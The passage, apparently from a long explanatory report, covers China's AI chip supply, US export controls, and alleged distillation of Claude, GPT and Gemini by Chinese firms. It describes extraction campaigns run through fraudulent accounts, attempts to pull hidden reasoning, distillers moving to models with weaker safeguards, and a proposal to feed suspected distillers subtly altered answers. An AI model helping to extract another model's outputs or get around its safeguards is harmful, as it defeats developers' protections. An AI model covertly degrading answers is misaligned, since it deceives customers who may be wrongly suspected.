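The H20 is good for inference but weak for training. If a model has to read 20 GB of weights for each token, an H20 could read them 200 times a second, compared with about 167 times for an H800, even though the H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic. This advantage shrinks when a host serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for a whole batch of requests and spends more of its time on arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. Matching that with H20s would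 take roughly 13,700 chips if arithmetic were the only limit.

Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models, which send tokens from chip to chip. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that each GB/s of link speed is enough to keep communication from slowing about 6.1 trillion operations per second. At peak 8-bit speed, an H800 would therefore need about 320 GB/s in each direction, and an H20 only 48. The H800 has 200 GB/s inside a server and about 50 between servers, which is why DeepSeek put so much work into overlapping communication with computation.

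Current Nvidia systems connect far more chips through fast links. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the American company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s, which are B300s sold with Nvidia's central processors. Each rack connects 72 of them at the full 1,800 GB/s, or 900 GB/s in each direction, and a B300 needs about 730 GB/s by DeepSeek's formula. Between racks, the speed drops to 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s.

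### Do the models run on cheaper hardware?

Some of the smaller models can run on older chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running V4-Flash on four of AMD's MI250 accelerators, a 2021 design. The system generated about 89 tokens per second for a single user and about 1,327 in total for 64 simultaneous users, or 21 each. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but the server would be obsolete for training a frontier model.

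The largest models need several chips just to hold their weights. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least five of the B300s used in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which have 288 GB of memory each. It would need ten H200s, which have 141 GB each according to *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026), or eighteen H800s.

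DeepSeek trained V3 with less computation than Reflection used for the initial training of Beam, and on older chips. Beam took 21.9 days and about 3.2 million chip-hours on GB300s, only slightly more than V3's 2.8 million on H800s, but each GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H800. The H800 was still one of the most powerful chips in the world when Nvidia introduced it, so it is mostly wrong to say that V3 was trained on cheaper hardware.

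Chinese companies may also pay more for the same chip. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on financing documents for a deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. The price was 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg put this at roughly 350% above the going US rate, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). The servers' owner, which describes itself on its website as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records.

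### What is known about each model's chips

DeepSeek disclosed that it used H800s for V3, and Moonshot disclosed the same for K2, the predecessor of K3 (InfoQ, 2025). The chips used for more recent models are harder to trace.

| Model | Documented | Alleged or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Trained on 2,048 H800s | |
| Kimi K2 | Trained on a cluster of H800s | |
| GLM-5 | Runs on Huawei's and other Chinese chips | Trained on Huawei chips |
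| DeepSeek V4 | Inference software tested on Nvidia and Huawei chips | Trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run it | Trained on GB300s, bought or used in Thailand |

Z.ai's claims about using Chinese chips for GLM-5 are about running the model, not training it. Reports that Huawei chips were also used for training circulated widely, but training a model on a chip is much harder than running one on it. Z.ai has a stronger reason than most companies to use domestic chips, because in January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports require a licence.

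DeepSeek tested V4's method for overlapping communication and computation on Nvidia and Huawei chips, but those tests don't show which chips it used to train the model. Reuters reported in February 2026 that a senior US official believed DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's current generation, which the US doesn't allow Chinese companies to buy.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the allegation about K3 in July 2026. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). The training claim is uncertain, because a company could also use such chips to serve customers or run experiments. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips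 for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) added that such purchases would also have got around China's own limits on importing Nvidia chips. That week, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor.

### Huawei's linked systems

A single Ascend 910C does about a third as much arithmetic as a B300, so Huawei compensates by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of them with optical links. SemiAnalysis estimates that the system can do about 300 thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 thousand trillion for a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's first Blackwell generation. That is about 1.7 times the arithmetic from more than five times as many chips, using roughly four times the power. China has plentiful electricity, so the power is less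 of a problem than making enough chips. In September 2025 Huawei announced plans for a system with 8,192 of its next chips.

Software is a further obstacle. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, explains that the version of vLLM for these chips is a separate codebase that rewrites large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and these vary by version. Operators may have to wait for someone to write the missing code before they can serve a new model on Ascend.

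Training models on Huawei's Ascend chips is possible but harder than on Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports some later progress, with post-training that updated all the parameters of the V4 models on a large Ascend system. Post-training usually processes far fewer tokens than initial training, so this is only partial evidence that Ascend could replace Nvidia for training a whole model.

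### How chips fall under the export rules

The US introduced export controls on 7 October 2022 to cut off China's AI industry from high-end chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls had to cover commercial buyers as well as the military because Beijing gives the military access to the best commercial AI.

The 2022 rule required a licence for a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100 barely met both thresholds. Nvidia could therefore avoid the licence requirement by slowing the links to 400 GB/s, as it did with the A800 and then the H800, whose TPP was more than three times the threshold. The Commerce Department later concluded that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic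 of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* blames the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, for relying too heavily on link speed and underestimating how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the 2022 test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped link speed as a criterion (Access Partnership, *Access Alert*) and added performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The density test stops designers from escaping the rule by selling many small, fast chips instead of one large one. The rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Some chips below those levels required prior notification to BIS (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products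 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). This tier started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit underneath:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 / 814 mm² ≈ 2.9

Both numbers are just below the limits. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H800 and restore full-speed links. As a result, Chinese companies wanted the H20 for inference, even though BIS had made it almost useless for large training runs.

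In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. It reversed course that summer and agreed to issue licences in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25%.

The H200 is a much bigger concession because it can do 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20 and has none of the H800's cuts. It belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, but older chips remain useful. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips, and that developers have kept using older generations for frontier training for about four years.

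### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Exports to China still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, provided the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and, according to *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026), a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. AMD's newer MI355X, at 8,000 GB/s, exceeds the bandwidth limit, as does the B300.

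An exporter must also show that US customers will not wait longer for their chips, and its shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the application must list the remote users based in China and a few other countries.

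Because BIS decides each case, the rule's effect depends on how readily its officials approve sales. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Chinese import limits can still hold up a delivery that Washington has approved.

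The rules for Chinese companies' operations abroad are stricter. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. BIS reminded exporters of this on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The requirement left open a simpler route, in which a foreign company buys the chips and rents them to a Chinese customer over the internet.

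BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said the rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The details here come from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone in the world who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. Existing data centres above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

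The threshold works out to:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H200s

or a little over 200 B300s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been well above it. But a company renting 758 H200s for five months could still do as much computation as V3's entire training run, if it used them as efficiently as DeepSeek did. A model like V4-Pro, with about three times V3's initial training computation, would take well over a year. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training a frontier model abroad and a smaller one to inference, because copies of a model can serve customers from several separate data centres. Facilities that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot simply split a single cluster between buildings.

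The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to customers headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had judged that those countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips ending up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS also formally withdrew most of the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration designed in January 2025, including its controls on model weights. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*).

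Congress is also considering controls on rented computing. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet. For almost twenty years BIS had not treated the sale of cloud computing as an export, so the November rule regulates the chips' delivery instead of the rental. The bill still needs to pass the Senate and be signed by the president. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats behind a companion Senate bill, S. 3519. Members have also proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make chips report their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over large sales to China. Any of these bills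 that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

The simplest way to avoid an export control is to buy chips before it starts. DeepSeek's backer, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. Chinese companies could then legally buy A800s, and from early 2023 H800s, until the October 2023 rule ended those sales. Stockpiled chips matter less as newer ones arrive. Companies also stockpile components, and Huawei still uses stored foreign high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip.

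Smuggling is now probably the largest gap in the controls. Researchers usually measure it in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by an H100's. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, but this understates its value for inference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to count nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips through 2025. Because police and reporters miss many cases, Epoch's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with 90% confidence that it is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

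Independent evidence also indicates smuggling, though in smaller amounts. The Financial Times found that smugglers had brought $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A sixfold difference is hard to explain by the common innocent causes of mismatched trade statistics, such as goods passing through a third country. According to Johnson, US policymakers are also examining the company Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China.

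Renting chips is easier than smuggling them because nobody has to move any hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance". *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold or deployed about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available for commercial rent. Renting 5% of those would give Chinese companies access to 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the smuggled compute Epoch could document. The legality of such rentals before November 2026 is contested. BIS made claims about it in its new rule, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge.

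Chinese-made chips are the remaining source. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, most of them with reduced performance, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's main limit is now its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, even with smuggled and stockpiled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, and their performance to become the main limit as the memory supply improves.

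### US and Chinese computing capacity

Epoch's smuggling figures allow a rough estimate of China's total. The 300,000 documented H100-equivalents equal about a quarter of what China got through legal imports and its own production, which must therefore have been about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives:

1.2 million + 0.66 million ≈ 1.9 million H100-equivalents

Smuggled chips would then make up 35% of the total. At the low end of Epoch's range, the total would be 1.5 million chips, 19% of them smuggled, and at the high end it would be 2.8 million, 57% of them smuggled. Even the highest total is well below the 20 million chips that American designers supplied worldwide over the same period. Most of those 20 million went to large American cloud companies, so the US advantage is probably around tenfold, although not all of these companies' data centres are in the United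 States.

The American side is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, about as much as China's entire stock of AI chips had at the end of 2025.

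Export policy could greatly change the ratio. The Institute for Progress forecast that in 2026 the US would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China if it banned all chip exports and stopped smuggling. Selling China the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia had proposed, would cut that to less than four times. If other American companies sold comparable chips too, China could gain slightly more than the US. The forecasts rest on extreme assumptions, and the institute favours tight controls, but they show that for the next few years the choice of which chips to license matters more than Huawei's output.

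### Do the controls keep Chinese models behind?

Chinese developers have often said that a lack of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, told a conference in Beijing that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve customers. DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation.

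These statements deserve some weight, because a Chinese executive who admits that the controls hurt gives Washington a reason to keep them. But a chip shortage is also a more flattering explanation for coming second than weaker research. The companies' actions are consistent with their statements. If Bloomberg's documents are accurate, Moonshot agreed to pay about four and a half times the American price for B300s. DeepSeek's peak-hour surcharges and Moonshot's pause in subscriptions also suggest that demand exceeded their capacity.

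Critics of the controls reply that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. The best example is DeepSeek's work on hiding the delays from slow communication between H800 chips, a weakness that the 2022 rule created. But American companies use most of DeepSeek's other efficiency methods too. Efficiency also doesn't make up for having fewer chips, because an American rival can apply DeepSeek's published methods to ten times as many.

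A more serious criticism is that the controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise. Rhodium Group's *All In*, written when the 2023 rule came out, described the policy as a bet that American innovation would outpace China's efforts to replace American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Nvidia profits from sales to China, so Huang had an obvious interest in opposing the controls, but the lost sales were real. However, separate US controls restrict the memory and manufacturing equipment Huawei needs. Together, the controls created demand for Huawei's Ascend chips and made it very hard for Huawei to meet it. Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's, so it has not yet filled the gap.

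Chip controls also have little effect on a model after its release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. American hosts can run Kimi K3 on as many Nvidia chips as they like. The controls can slow the training of Moonshot's next model and limit how many customers it serves from its own machines, but they do not limit how widely Americans use the models it has released.

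Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing capacity alone would imply. If American capacity grows 2.5 times a year, a tenfold advantage equals about two and a half years of growth, yet most estimates put Chinese models between three and ten months behind. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by using efficient designs, concentrating their chips on a few models, renting chips abroad, or learning from the outputs of American models. National totals are also a crude guide to how much computing capacity one company can use for one model.

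H200 sales could test the argument for controls. If a shortage of chips is the main cause of the lag, Chinese companies that receive many H200s should narrow their gap with the frontier within a model generation or so, mostly in skills that depend on large training runs. Z.ai could serve as a comparison as long as the Entity List keeps it from buying them. The test would fail if all the companies improved equally, or if those with new chips used them only to serve customers. The November rule offers the opposite test. Once the 90 days run out in February 2027, developers that relied on rented chips abroad should fall behind those that did not.

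Figures for total training computation, including failed runs and experiments, would help to settle the claim about efficiency. If Chinese models reached a given score with much less computation than American models released at the same time, the controls might have taught Chinese developers a lasting skill. If they needed about as much, Chinese developers would be reaching the same scores later. American companies rarely publish such figures, and Chinese ones usually leave out the experiments. Purchases by Chinese developers who can choose freely between an H200 and Huawei's Ascend would be useful evidence about Huawei, but Beijing's import limits currently make such choices hard to observe.

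## Distillation: learning from the outputs of US models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. US agencies and companies accuse most of the leading Chinese developers of using outputs from Claude, GPT and other American models this way without permission. Anthropic alone attributes about 190 million exchanges with Claude in 2026 to five of these developers. Distillation probably explains part of the Chinese models' skill at coding and multi-step tasks. It explains much less of their general knowledge and little of their efficiency.

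### Two ways to copy a model

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in a 2015 paper that gave distillation its name, trained a small "student" model to match all the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else 3%. The student learns the right answer, and also that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Tuesday. Training reduces the quantity

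L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The other form of distillation uses only the text the teacher writes. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student's error on that token is −log q(Canberra), and the example doesn't show how likely the teacher was to write "Sydney". Over many samples, the teacher would write "Sydney" about 7% of the time, so the average error approaches L. Training on written answers therefore has the same objective but needs more examples.

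A customer of a paid service can normally train a model only on the written answers, because the service returns text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Training one model to match another's probabilities is also harder when the two split text into different tokens, as rival companies' models usually do. Outsiders can download Kimi's weights and compute all of its probabilities, but Claude's weights are not public.

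A teacher model's answers are more valuable for training when they include its reasoning, which closed developers usually hide or summarise. Anthropic trained student models on output from Claude Opus 4.8 to measure the difference. Students that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, and those that saw only summaries scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). This shows how much the full reasoning helps, but measuring the total gain from distillation would also require the students' scores before training.

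### Ordinary uses

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it published six small models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets other companies distil its models too.

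Researchers have also trained models on the outputs of American companies' models for years. In 2023 a Stanford team made a chatbot called Alpaca by training Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, so the current dispute is about permission and scale rather than the technique.

### What the American companies reported

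In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed companies based in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) contains much larger numbers.

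| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
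| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The table is a poor guide to how fast the practice grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detection. But in July, DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times its entire February total.

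Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, from account data that matched senior employees' public profiles, and in some cases from other companies' observations. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip controls that hold them back. But the accusations are specific, and OpenAI and Google describe similar activity.

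DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected rather than to produce new training material. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models' work. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, some customers trying Kimi were actually getting replies from Claude. The allegation doesn't affect CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the weights itself.

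### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

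The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly copied and, for some companies, the skills it was after. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called this detail unusually specific, but the claims are still allegations. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no counts of exchanges or accounts that outsiders could check against other records. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core", but the amount of copying doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from it.

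Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and most of the twelve came out later, including GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but even then, Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence.

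The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect and use the data. That is enough time for the data to influence the last stages of post-training but not K3's initial training.

In April, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the more modest claim that companies that distil American models cannot reproduce their full capabilities but can sell similar models at a lower price (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). This does not strictly contradict the agencies, since a company could still build its whole strategy around imperfect copies.

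The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. The data itself could have cost very little. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. If GPT-4o had written all of them at 1,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $15,000 at OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens. DeepSeek might instead have saved on the research needed to produce equally good examples, but that saving is much harder to estimate.

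### Replies from China

DeepSeek answered the accusation about R1 when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model in September 2025. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it acknowledged that V3's training data came from the web and so included text that OpenAI's models had written. This reply covers only DeepSeek's R1 and predates the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

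The Chinese government rejected Kratsios's accusations in April 2026. Its embassy in Washington called the American position an unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said China takes protecting intellectual property seriously. This general denial doesn't address the account records that Anthropic says it has.

### How much of the models' ability this explains

Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens. If each exchange gave the Chinese company 2,000 tokens of usable text, the totals would compare with the companies' initial training data like this:

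| Company | Text from Claude | Initial training data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 302 billion tokens | 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 0.8% |
| Moonshot | 46 billion tokens | 15.5 trillion (Kimi K2) | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek | 24 billion tokens | 33 trillion (V4-Pro) | 0.07% |

These models only give a sense of scale, since all three came out before the periods Anthropic counted. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's ratio would be only about 4%. Chinese models must therefore get most of their general knowledge from other sources.

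Post-training needs far less data, so the same volumes are large by comparison. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about fifteen times the 800,000 examples it used to teach its small models to reason. Training on such examples can work well. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics contest. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without examples from a teacher model. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and its score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%.

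Imitation improves knowledge much less. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and coding, because they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge. The models were small and the answers they were trained on contained little reasoning, so the result may understate how much a student like Kimi K3 can learn. Still, it fits the later experiments if examples mainly teach a model to make better use of what it already knows.

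If that is right, distillation should help Chinese models most in the skills their developers targeted, which according to Anthropic were mainly coding, tool use and reasoning. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it did better on agent tasks and short coding problems than on very hard mathematics. But its developer could have got the same results by concentrating its own training on coding, so test scores alone cannot show whether distillation helped.

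Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A company without a full training process for a skill can gain a lot by quickly distilling the best model at that skill. But the article argues that most distillation is fairly harmless data processing, in which a model reads and refines a large amount of existing text to produce a few good training examples. Many models can do this, so a company that lost access to Claude could often use another.

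The companies' published methods are also evidence against the idea that copying is central to their work. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1, by giving the V3 base model problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones, without any worked examples. During this training, its score on the 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, told *Nature* that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed OpenAI's examples. Training on Claude's outputs also couldn't have given DeepSeek latent attention or its other efficiency methods. However, a company that describes how it trained on "synthetic data" doesn't have to name the model that wrote it.

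The timing of the documented campaigns limits how much they can explain. DeepSeek published the V4 preview in April 2026, when Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges by the company. The 12.1 million exchanges came in July, too late to affect the model that CAISI tested. Anthropic says Alibaba used its campaign to improve Qwen3.5, among other models, but Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February and the 151 million exchanges date from May to July. Earlier copying that Anthropic missed, or copying from OpenAI and Google, could account for what these campaigns don't explain.

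Distillation has probably shortened Chinese models' lag behind US models in coding and agent work, perhaps by a lot for companies with weaker post-training. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months it saved. The public evidence doesn't justify the word "core", although the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

### Defences and what they cost

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The reduction is in how much of Claude's reasoning they collect, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic now restricts what customers can do with that reasoning, runs classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts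 more expensive. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

Defences against distillation also burden honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers whose software changes earlier parts of a conversation may have to rewrite that software, and that the temporary workaround can use many more output tokens. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

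Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, because distillers are paying customers. The traffic it turned away reportedly came to trillions of tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $4 million as input or $20 million as output. Anthropic acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier for a company in its position.

The 90 to 99% figure covers only activity that Anthropic can see. Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, then gave up and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Unless other American companies adopt similar defences, Anthropic's may mostly push distillers towards those companies' models. If they do adopt them, Chinese models that depend on distillation should start to fall behind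 in coding and agent work during 2027.

The three agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make stolen data less useful, but a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

### Is breaking the terms of use theft?

Breaking a company's terms of use is a breach of contract, which is not theft in itself. The company can close the account and sue for damages, although it might struggle to collect them from a business in China. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three laboratories of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's February post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

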